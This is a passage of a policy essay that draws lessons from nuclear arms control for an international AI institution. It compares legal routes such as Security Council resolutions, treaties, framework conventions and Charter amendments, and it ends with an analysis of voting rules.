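Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had made his representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised version on 14 June 1946. He kept international management of dangerous activities but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. His main addition was punishment, whereas the earlier report, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, had relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate penalties. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech, Baruch proposed that governments fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto them. He wanted punishment to be swift because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months.

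The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its know-how only once the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban the bomb first and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Control bodies would sit under the Security Council, where the veto would remain, and each government would punish violations under its own law.

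Each side had asked the other to take the larger risk first. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that Baruch's sequence was bad for Moscow because the Authority would have surveyed uranium deposits early on. The Soviet Union would have revealed one of its few secrets, and the United States could then have walked away with its arsenal intact. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained at the time that the Soviets held only two cards, their uranium and the state of their research, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Gromyko's sequence was no better for Washington, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs in return for a promise it could not check.

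On 30 December 1946, the Commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals. Ten members voted for it, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a cable sent that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). Gromyko objected that the control system lay outside the Security Council, that limiting the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter, and that prohibition had to come first.

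The vote had no effect because the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6 in November 1948, according to a chronology in the nuclear archive of the advocacy group ICAAD, but that had no effect either. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### Why the plan failed

Baruch made the veto his main issue, but it was probably not the main obstacle. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that if a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war. Great powers could make that threat without a Council vote, and a vote would not have made it less dangerous.

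Others blame the advantage the plan gave the United States. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues conclude Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. They draw the lesson that rivals will never see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead in AI.

It is also possible that Stalin would have refused any plan. He had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers from Stalin's files showing that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control with inspection bodies. The change was probably tactical, since one of his scientific advisers had just warned that seeming to oppose all verification made the Soviet Union look weak.

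American officials were hardly more committed. By the middle of 1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Many officials expected the United States to keep its nuclear monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviets had only low-grade uranium and could not exploit it quickly.

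Zaidi and Dafoe, who acknowledge that their sources are mostly American, conclude that the Baruch Plan had more than enough reasons to fail. If so, its failure is weak evidence about whether a better sequence would have worked. Their account of a conflict between reassurance and security is more useful. Any inspection thorough enough to satisfy Washington that there was no secret Soviet bomb programme would also have shown the US air force where to strike. The American fear that inspectors would take AI secrets home is a version of the same conflict.

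### The weaker bargain that lasted

President Eisenhower proposed a much more modest agency in 1953, and the IAEA began work in 1957 with both superpowers as members. Its job was to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy and check that its help did not serve military purposes. It did not own the world's uranium or run the dangerous plants. In the early years, its inspectors saw only the material and equipment that governments chose to place under safeguards, often because a supplier required it.

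The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, gave the International Atomic Energy Agency most of its inspection work. The treaty divides its members by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

| States | What they gave | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| The five that had tested by then: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China | A promise not to help others obtain nuclear weapons, and to negotiate on disarmament in good faith, with no deadline | Fewer nuclear rivals, and no duty to accept safeguards |
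| All other members | A promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, with IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material | A recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology, and assurance that their neighbours were under the same checks |
| India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined | Nothing | Freedom from the treaty's limits, but less access to foreign nuclear supplies |

This bargain was possible partly because it required so little of the states with nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz describes their work, add that it came only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. Many smaller states signed because they valued a neighbour's promise not to get it either. Today the treaty has 191 parties.

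President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since bombs are expensive and many countries that could have built them relied on American protection. South Africa shows the treaty's usefulness more clearly. It dismantled its small arsenal, joined the treaty in 1991 and let IAEA inspectors check its account of what it had done. Without a treaty and an inspectorate, it would have been much harder for South Africa to convince other countries that it had disarmed.

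Emery-Xu and colleagues propose a similar bargain for AI, an "NPT+" that would limit the spread of advanced AI, set norms for its use and share its benefits. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly aims to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and it only weakly constrains those that already have them. That approach would suit the threat of terrorists or rogue governments obtaining powerful models. It is a poor fit for loss of control, because the companies most likely to lose control of a frontier system are in the two countries that such a bargain would treat most leniently.

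### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Safeguards under the treaty originally worked much like an audit. A state declared its nuclear material, and inspectors checked the records, measured samples, and used seals and cameras to check that none had been removed. On routine inspections, they could visit only agreed points in declared facilities. West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries had pressed for these limits because they feared that inspectors would learn commercial secrets.

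Iraq was a member of the IAEA, whose inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha during the 1980s and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the kind that can explode, in buildings the inspectors did not visit, some of them on the same site. Its main method used large electromagnets. American scientists had used this method for the first atomic bombs and then dropped it as inefficient, so few analysts were looking for it. The 1946 consultants had worried that inspectors would not recognise a new kind of factory, but Iraq's programme showed that an old kind could also go undetected.

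Inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme only after the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them far wider powers and governments passed them intelligence. They also learned that after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had started a rushed project to turn its safeguarded reactor fuel into a bomb between inspections, so even the audited material was less secure than it had looked. The IAEA could already request special inspections at other sites, but it had not used this right to search for secret ones and had little information about where to look.

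In May 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each state concludes with the IAEA. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, relevant research that uses no nuclear material, its production and export of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two hours' notice. They can wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles that show whether someone has handled enriched uranium or plutonium. The agency can now check whether a declaration is complete as well as accurate.

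More than 140 states have the protocol in force, but it is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline it. Iran applied it for several years without ratifying it, and stopped in 2021. If the founders had put wide access into the treaty in 1968, they might have lost the industrial countries whose membership mattered most. It took a scandal to change those governments' minds. A designer who has to accept narrow access at the start should at least provide a way to widen it that does not require each suspected state's consent.

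### Why the superpowers let each other in

The most intrusive nuclear inspections were in treaties between Washington and Moscow. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while each other's inspectors watched, and each kept a permanent team at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited long-range weapons. Its inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count the warheads on it. The host could cover the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

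This was possible partly because missiles are large, easy to count and have few civilian uses, so a visit to a missile base reveals little about the rest of an economy. Satellites had already photographed most of the bases. The two arsenals were also similar in size, so each government gained roughly as much as it conceded, which was not the case in 1946. Since no international staff took part, neither side had to share what it learned with a third country.

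None of that was enough without a political change. The superpowers had also limited long-range missiles in 1972, but they relied on satellites and allowed no inspections on the ground. The Soviet position on inspections shifted only under Mikhail Gorbachev. The United States had demanded inspections almost anywhere at any time, but it retreated in 1987 when Moscow seemed ready to agree, because American agencies and contractors did not want Soviet visitors in their most secret facilities. A complete ban made narrower inspections easier to accept, because if neither side may have any missiles of a certain type, a single one proves cheating and nobody has to keep count.

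The INF Treaty had no end date, but its inspections stopped in 2001. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of developing and fielding a banned missile after the inspections ended. Inspections might not have prevented this, but the treaty's negotiators had assumed they would be unnecessary once the old missiles were gone.

### No limits and no final document in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and that Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also stopped the required data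 exchanges, although both governments said they were still keeping to the treaty's limits.

New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia had used in 2021. Putin offered to observe the limits informally for another year, and Washington never formally replied. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary for arms control, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power no longer made sense, given China's growing arsenal and the Russian short-range weapons that New START left out. China refuses to join while its forces are so much smaller. The United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads, and analysts expect China to have about 1,000 by 2030. Russia wants Britain and France included. At the end of September, no talks on a successor had begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

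New START's limits outlasted its inspections by almost six years. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, pointed out that American intelligence could still watch for violations without Russian help, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. An AI agreement could not count on lasting that long without inspections, because a satellite can see a missile silo but not what a data centre is computing.

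The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force, but its members have not agreed on a substantive final document at a review conference since 2010. They hold these conferences about every five years and adopt the document by consensus. In 2015 the United States blocked it over a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East. Russia blocked the 2022 document over references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia, which Russian troops had occupied.

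The 2026 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference ended on 22 May after four weeks. The last draft stated that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on this language. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the text to a decision. An attempt to save only the part about improving the review process failed because Russia, China and Iran opposed it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

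Each failure had wider causes than one stubborn government. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026) recalls that the open clashes of 2015 and 2022 hid wide disappointment with weak drafts. Flatoff and Kimball found that in 2026 the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments, though they disagreed about almost everything else. The final draft no longer included calls for a New START successor or for human control over nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

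Still, a failed conference does not suspend the treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reminded members that they keep their obligations, and IAEA inspectors go on working under agreements that do not need renewal every five years. She also warned the nuclear powers that, in the longer term, they could not expect other countries to keep renouncing the bomb while they neglected their own promise to disarm. The next review conference is in 2031.

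### How far AI resembles nuclear technology

The closest counterpart to uranium is the advanced AI chip. Very few companies can make the best ones, and training a frontier model takes large numbers of them. But chips are easier to hide than nuclear material because they emit no radiation. A bomb also physically requires a minimum amount of uranium, while better methods keep lowering the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability. Unlike a thief with plutonium, anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them, without training anything. Controlling chips could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but could not contain it once it had leaked.

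Engineered pathogens fit the comparison less well. Laboratories all over the world have the basic materials and equipment, and microbes multiply by themselves. This is close to the situation the 1946 consultants were glad to have avoided, in which atomic energy could be produced from a material as common as clay.

Large AI data centres are visible because they need a great deal of electricity and cooling, but their purpose is harder to determine. The same building can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and neither use leaves anything like the particles that IAEA inspectors collect. Hatz cites Baker's more hopeful view that verification could become about as manageable as in nuclear arms control, provided it concentrates on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance.

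Governments ran nearly all nuclear work in the 1940s, whereas companies build most frontier AI. This difference matters less than critics of the nuclear comparison often suggest. The IAEA has inspected privately owned power stations for decades, because the state signs the agreement and then requires its companies to comply. Private ownership may even help, since governments are more willing to admit foreigners to a company's building than to a weapons laboratory. But a government may know too little about its own companies' work to declare it accurately.

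A more serious difference between nuclear technology and AI is their civilian value. In 1946 cheap atomic power was still a hope, so restraint meant giving up little at the time. AI already matters throughout the economy, and limits on it would be expensive immediately. Its economic value also makes access to AI a better reward for countries that accept limits than access to reactors ever was.

The difference that usually gets the most attention is that everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while governments still disagree about whether AI poses an existential risk. But the Baruch Plan failed despite this shared horror, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than twenty years later. Stalin does not seem to have feared the bomb much, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. They identify what may be a deeper problem, which is that nobody has found a point at which more capable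 AI stops being an advantage. With nuclear weapons, more warheads add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, and this made it possible for rivals to accept equal limits. Unless the United States and China come to believe that AI has a similar point, or that going further is too dangerous for both, each will see a limit mainly as a risk of falling behind.

Hatz defends the comparison despite such differences. Of the 43 works she reviews, those on international institutions often discuss the IAEA as a model, but most also stress its limits, including its trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software. Many of the researchers would combine parts of several institutions instead of copying one. Her main finding is that a nuclear precedent can be useful even where it does not fit, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, offers examples of failed designs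 to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss.

That is reasonable, but her selection favours the conclusion. She included only works that draw on a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI, so most of their authors presumably already found the comparison helpful. An analogy that counts as useful whether or not it fits is also hard to prove wrong. It is safer to borrow an explanation of why something worked, and then check whether the same conditions hold for AI.

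### What to carry over to an AI institution

The nuclear lesson about the order of concessions still applies, because it depends on rivalry and not on uranium. Each stage should leave either side tolerably safe if the other withdraws. This is a reason for the institution in the Call for Control to start with reports of serious incidents, which reveal relatively little about how a company trains its models. A register of every large data centre would be a bad first step if only one side's data centres were still secret, because only that side would be giving up secrets.

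The lesson from Iraq also applies to AI, because governments may be tempted to work outside declared sites whatever the technology. An AI inspectorate that can visit only the data centres a government lists would give false comfort, and hidden computing may be harder to find than Iraq's magnets were. The inspectorate needs some right to ask about undeclared sites and access to intelligence on where they might be.

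The superpower treaties suggest that the United States and China should at first negotiate any limits on their frontier AI development between themselves. They could inspect each other on equal terms without showing their secrets to an international staff. Other governments would have to rely on a bargain they did not negotiate, so they have good reason to ask for something in return. If the two countries offer them access to AI or a share in decisions, the agreement should specify how much and by when, unlike the vague disarmament promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

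Finally, the institution's routine work should not depend on regular agreement among its members. IAEA inspections continued through three failed review conferences, while New START's limits ended on a fixed date because nobody had negotiated a replacement. Expiry dates are still a fair answer to the American fear of a permanent global regulator, but they suit an agency's extra powers better than its basic duty to check compliance. A rule that keeps the old limits in force during negotiations would make a lapse less likely.

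## Choosing the legal route to new powers

Governments can give an international body new powers in roughly six ways, and the easier ones tend to produce weaker powers. Designers should therefore decide what the body is for before choosing a route. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) groups 49 proposals for new AI institutions under seven functions: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, doing joint research, and distributing benefits or access.

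The UN's Scientific Panel already works on scientific consensus, and the Global Dialogue works on political consensus. The institution in the Call for Control would add coordination through common standards. It would also provide some emergency response by convening states when a system crosses a capability threshold. If the Call's phrase "enable verification" means real inspections, the institution would also help with enforcement. These functions may need different legal routes, because anyone can publish a standard but inspectors need a government's permission to enter a building.

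| Route | Votes needed | Who can stop it | Whom it binds | Precedent and time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body under the General Assembly | A majority of those voting, and two thirds for the budget | No single state | The UN itself, but no state | Scientific Panel on AI: 11 months from the resolution to the first report |
| A wider mandate for an existing agency | Whatever the agency's rules require | Depends on the agency, though a state can usually refuse new inspections | Members that accept the new duties | IAEA Additional Protocol: about four years to agree a model text, then state by state |
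| A Security Council resolution | Nine of 15 | Any permanent member | All 193 UN members | Resolution 1540: seven months |
| A new treaty organisation | Whatever the negotiators agree, then ratifications | Any participant if the talks require consensus; otherwise states can only stay out | States that ratify | IAEA: three and a half years |
| A framework convention with later protocols | The same, repeated for each protocol | The same, at each stage | States that ratify each text | Ozone treaties: seven years from the first talks to binding cuts |
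| An amendment to the UN Charter | 129 votes, then 129 ratifications | Any permanent member, or any 65 members together | All 193 UN members | Larger Security Council: 20 months from the vote, after years of dispute |

The order is only approximate. For example, a framework convention is easier to sign than a treaty with inspectors, but its members have to negotiate the difficult parts later.

### Using the bodies that already exist

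The General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel despite American opposition, and a body under the Assembly can do more than write reports. In December 2016, after Russia had repeatedly vetoed Security Council action on Syria, the Assembly voted by 105 to 15, with 52 abstentions, to set up an office to collect evidence of crimes in the war there. Prosecutors in several countries have used the office's files. But the Assad government never let the investigators in, and the Assembly had no power to compel it to. An AI body created this way could collect incident reports and assess models that companies chose to submit, but it could not demand access to a laboratory.

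Governments can also widen an existing agency's mandate. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil prefers this to one global AI agency. He argues that autonomous weapons, surveillance and poorer countries' access to AI are separate problems that need separate institutions, and that a broad agency would struggle with its members' conflicting priorities. The institution in the Call is narrower than the agency he criticises, but his point about evidence is harder to answer. Governments broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous but not about long-term risks from AI, so an agency might not know what to work on first.

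How hard it is to give an agency new powers depends on whether its founding treaty already allows the new work. The IAEA could offer its Additional Protocol under its existing statute, so a decision by its board was enough. Changing the statute requires a two-thirds vote and then ratification by two thirds of the members. IAEA members approved a larger board in 1999, but by 2025 too few had ratified the change for it to take effect.

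Maas and Villalobos observe that states increasingly prefer adapting old institutions to creating new ones. This has put AI on many agendas but produced few legal duties. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) describes the results as soft law (commitments without legal force) and finds that governments kept control of what they negotiated and carried out.

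### A Security Council order to every state

The Security Council can bind every UN member without waiting for them to ratify a treaty. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked it to require all states to criminalise the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The United States negotiated a draft among the permanent members, and the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, according to Ahlström's *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*. By comparison, the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to enter into force after signature.

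The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* bars states from supporting private groups or individuals who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to pass and enforce laws against such efforts, and to control dangerous materials, borders and exports. Every country therefore has a legal duty to stop a private group from making a biological weapon, whether or not it has joined the Biological Weapons Convention. The resolution set up a committee to review states' reports, but it created no inspectorate and set no penalties. It left existing treaties and the IAEA's responsibilities unchanged.

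At an open meeting six days before the vote, most delegations supported the aim but had reservations about the Council making general law for all other states. *The Security Council as World Legislature* (Talmon 2005) records that Costa Rica had already said the Council was legislating for the first time when it passed a 2001 resolution on terrorism. Ahlström finds nothing in the Charter that clearly forbids such resolutions, though he notes a legal argument that the Council may make only recommendations about armaments in general.

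Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) predicted that the resolution's effect would depend largely on whether the committee and supportive states could get it implemented everywhere. Progress was slow. Only 59 of the 191 members reported on time, and 62 had not reported two years after the vote. Many of those that did report listed existing laws, which often did not cover private groups. The committee had no more than eight experts in its early years. Ahlström adds that the states that reported accounted for most of the trade in the relevant goods, so the gap was less serious than it looks. The Council first gave the committee a two-year mandate, but in 2022 extended it for another ten years, according to the UAE Mission to the UN.

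Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the Council in September 2026 for agreements to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, Hürriyet Daily News reports. Such a ban is the best candidate for a similar resolution, because all five permanent members have reasons to keep these weapons from terrorists. Loss of control would be much harder to cover. Resolution 1540 applies to people who act without any state's lawful authority, which would exclude a company that trains a model with its government's permission. The Council could write a wider definition, but the United States and China could each veto it.

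### A new treaty, all at once or in stages

An organisation with inspectors normally needs a treaty, because states have to consent to inspections on their territory. The exception is when the Security Council orders inspections, as it did in Iraq in 1991. The IAEA's statute took effect three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed the agency. Serious negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors access to private chemical plants, began in the early 1980s, and the treaty took effect in April 1997. The IAEA was quicker partly because its first inspectors were allowed to see so little.

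American ratification is particularly difficult because a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Maas and Villalobos note that US policy has been moving towards non-binding agreements. Even a president who wanted an AI organisation might choose an agreement that didn't need the Senate's approval, and a successor could drop it as easily as it was made.

A framework convention lets states commit in stages. They first ratify a treaty that sets general duties and establishes a regular conference. The conference then negotiates protocols with specific obligations, and each protocol binds only the states that ratify it. Governments can therefore start to cooperate before they agree on limits, and can settle the details as the science develops.

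Protecting the ozone layer is the standard example of success. Talks began in 1982, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 required little more than cooperation on research. Two months later, British scientists published evidence of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed to cut ozone-depleting chemicals in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which took effect in January 1989. Every UN member has since joined both treaties.

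The climate convention of 1992 shows what can go wrong. The United States ratified it within months but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding limits on rich countries' emissions and took effect only in 2005. The economic cost of limits makes frontier AI more like climate change than the ozone problem, though it resembles the ozone problem in that only a few companies make the product. DuPont, the largest American producer of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, came to support limits once substitutes looked feasible, but nobody has a substitute for frontier AI.

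The convention that dealt with autonomous weapons in November 2026 is also a framework convention, and its consensus rule prevented its members from agreeing to negotiate a binding protocol. Drafters of the convention that Singapore's foreign minister proposed should settle how protocols will be adopted before members know which limits they will want to block.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it on the first day. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security. This exemption probably made the convention easier to sign, but would be a serious gap in a treaty on loss of control over AI.

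### Leaving a blocked forum

If one or two governments keep blocking a treaty, the others can negotiate it in a separate forum. In 1996 the parties to the conventional weapons convention agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them. Canada then invited supporters of a ban to write their own treaty, which they adopted in Oslo under rules that allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote. In 2006 a review conference of the same convention failed to agree on negotiations over cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway then invited governments to negotiate a separate treaty on them.

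Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets rules for exports of conventional weapons, at the last negotiating conference on 28 March 2013. Supporters then took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The Assembly also called the conference that wrote the treaty banning nuclear weapons. That conference adopted the treaty in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. The Global Governance Forum points out that civil society groups began the push for both the landmine treaty and the nuclear ban.

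| Treaty | From the start of the separate process to an adopted text | Entry into force | Major military powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | 11 months, from October 1996 | March 1999 | The United States, Russia and China |
| Cluster munitions | 15 months, from February 2007 | August 2010 | The United States, Russia and China |
| Arms trade | Five days, after more than six years of UN talks | December 2014 | Russia, and the United States, which signed but never ratified |
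| Nuclear ban | About six months, from December 2016 | January 2021 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

These negotiations were much faster than the talks on autonomous weapons, which have lasted more than ten years. But major powers stayed out, especially when a treaty would have required them to give up more. China joined the Arms Trade Treaty, which bans no type of weapon, in 2020, while no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban, which would require it to disarm.

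A treaty can still influence countries outside it. Legal trade in landmines almost ended after the 1997 landmine treaty, and successive American governments restricted their use of mines for years without joining. But a treaty's influence weakens when its members feel threatened. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Leaders of three of those countries signed the Call for Control a few months later. Members of an AI treaty might also leave if a rival outside it gained a dangerous lead.

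The landmine treaty also differs from an AI treaty because a country that clears its own mines makes its people safer whatever other governments do, while a country that limits its own AI companies remains exposed to systems built elsewhere. The absence of the United States or China would therefore matter much more for an AI treaty.

### Amending the UN Charter

Article 108, in Chapter XVIII of the UN Charter, requires an amendment to win the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly's members and then be ratified by two thirds of all UN members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. With 193 members, both thresholds are 129. Absent and abstaining states count in the total, so an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The 117 votes that appointed the Scientific Panel's members would have been 12 short, and the 79 votes for Russia's AI draft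 would have been 50 short. Sixty-five governments can block an amendment by not ratifying it.

Article 109 of the UN Charter allows a general conference to review the whole Charter. Calling one requires 129 votes in the General Assembly and the votes of any nine Security Council members, so no permanent member can veto it. Each state has one vote at the conference, which recommends changes by a two-thirds majority. But these changes take effect only after 129 states, including all five permanent members, have ratified them.

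UN members have amended the Charter in only three rounds since 1945, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*. In 1963 they voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 to 15 members and the Economic and Social Council from 18 to 27. In 1965 they adjusted Article 109 to match the larger Security Council, and in 1971 they enlarged the Economic and Social Council again, to 54. Each round of amendments took between 20 months and two and a half years to enter into force.

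The 1963 vote on the Security Council is encouraging for reformers because all five permanent members ratified the change within 21 months, although only one had voted for it. The US Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *United Nations Charter Amendments* (1965) records 97 votes in favour, 11 against and 4 abstentions. China, whose seat the government in Taiwan then held, voted in favour, France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained.

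A vote against an amendment is therefore not always a final refusal. However, none of the three rounds took anything important from the permanent members. President Lyndon Johnson assured the Senate that these members would keep the veto. The enlargement also took much longer than the 20 months from vote to entry into force, because the Soviet Union had opposed any amendment from 1956 to 1963 while Taiwan held China's seat.

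The Article 109 Coalition, a group of civil society organisations, is campaigning for a review conference. It launched its campaign at the UN in September 2025, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Article 109 Coalition launches at UNGA*. Its director, Heba Aly, told Devex in *Heba Aly on the fight to give two-thirds of the world* that AI is among the problems the UN cannot address. She wants a conference to give more power to the countries that were still colonies when the founders wrote the Charter, which make up about two thirds of today's members.

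Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* (2026) adds the historical argument that smaller states accepted the veto in 1945 only on condition that a conference would reconsider it within ten years. Article 109 guaranteed only that, if no conference had met by the Assembly's tenth session, members would vote on whether to hold one, with a lower majority required. In 1955 members supported a conference in principle but left the date to a committee, which was to wait for "auspicious international circumstances". According to Bellion-Jourdan's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* (2026), the committee stopped meeting in the late 1960s.

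The campaign has some political support. Truthdig reports that Kazakhstan and The Gambia have formally endorsed it, Romania has called for a conference, and Brazil, India and South Africa have jointly urged one. A gathering of former heads of state and government added its support in June 2026, according to the Article 109 Coalition's *Former world leaders call for invoking Article 109 in Madrid* (2026). This support is still far short of the 129 votes needed. The Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* gives a timetable with an Assembly resolution in 2027 and a conference in 2030. The campaign wanted 100 member organisations by the end of 2025 and had just over 40 that November, according to Radio Free's *a bold campaign to confront global crises* (2025).

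Critics fear that reopening the Charter would lose more than it gained, because governments might not agree today to its ban on the use of force between states or its commitment to promote human rights. Bellion-Jourdan describes related worries that the conference would get stuck, like the negotiations on Security Council reform, or that current conflicts would obstruct it. The fear of a worse text seems exaggerated, because any change would need the same 129 ratifications and the consent of all five permanent members. A failed conference is more likely. It could use up years of diplomatic effort and weaken existing rules if governments attacked them openly.

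The institution proposed in the Call does not need a Charter amendment. Governments would need an amendment to remove the veto or let the Assembly bind states, but those reforms would be too slow for anyone worried about frontier AI.

### Which route suits each task

The leaders behind the Call deliberately left the legal form open. Stubb said he personally preferred a new UN body like the IAEA but did not want some governments' reservations about the UN to delay the initiative, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Støre suggested the G7 and G20 as more focused forums for advancing the discussion. Britain plans to make AI central to its 2027 G20 presidency. Neither group can make binding law, though either could prepare a text for others to adopt.

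Convening states is the easiest task. The General Assembly could decide by resolution that members will meet within two weeks of a defined event, and ask the Scientific Panel to report whether the event has happened. The Panel is not allowed to recommend policy, but whether a model has passed a particular test is a factual question. The same resolution could set up a voluntary system for incident reports. The states that met could not order a pause in development without a treaty or a Security Council resolution.

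Existing bodies such as the ITU could publish voluntary standards without a new treaty. Binding standards would suit a protocol to a framework convention, because governments could join the convention while experts were still working out reliable tests. If governments want every state to outlaw the use of AI to make biological weapons, a Security Council resolution would be faster and would also apply to countries that never join the convention.

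Verification needs a treaty, and which states join matters more than how quickly they agree. The Call's signatories could probably write one among themselves in a year or two, judging by the landmine and cluster munition treaties. The treaty's inspectors could develop and test their methods in those countries, but they would have no right to enter American or Chinese laboratories. An agreement between the United States and China would cover those laboratories, and a later protocol could extend it to other states.

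## Choosing the voting rule

Whichever legal route governments take, the founding text has to specify how members make decisions. A lower voting threshold makes decisions more likely, but it gives states a reason to stay out if they expect to lose votes, or to leave if they do lose them.

The UN's founders faced this trade-off in 1945. Any member of the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, could block action, and the League had also struggled without the United States. The founders let only the Security Council's five permanent members block a decision, which the great powers had made a condition for creating the UN. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) recounts that when smaller states objected, the American senator Tom Connally told their delegates they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they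 had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy. In 1946, Bernard Baruch tried to exempt atomic violations from the veto, but failed.

### How small chances of refusal add up

Suppose 128 states, the number of parties to the convention that dealt with autonomous weapons, consider a text, and each independently accepts it with the same probability. Under a consensus rule all of them have to accept, so the chance of success is that probability raised to the 128th power. If each state has a 0.99 probability of accepting, the chance of success is about 0.28. The table compares this with a two-thirds vote, which needs 86 of the 128, and with a body in which only five veto holders matter.

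| Chance that each state accepts | All 128 accept | At least 86 of 128 accept | All five veto holders accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Practically never | 6% | 8% |
| 70% | Practically never | 79% | 17% |
| 90% | About once in 700,000 tries | Almost always | 59% |
| 99% | 28% | Almost always | 95% |
| 99.9% | 88% | Almost always | 99.5% |

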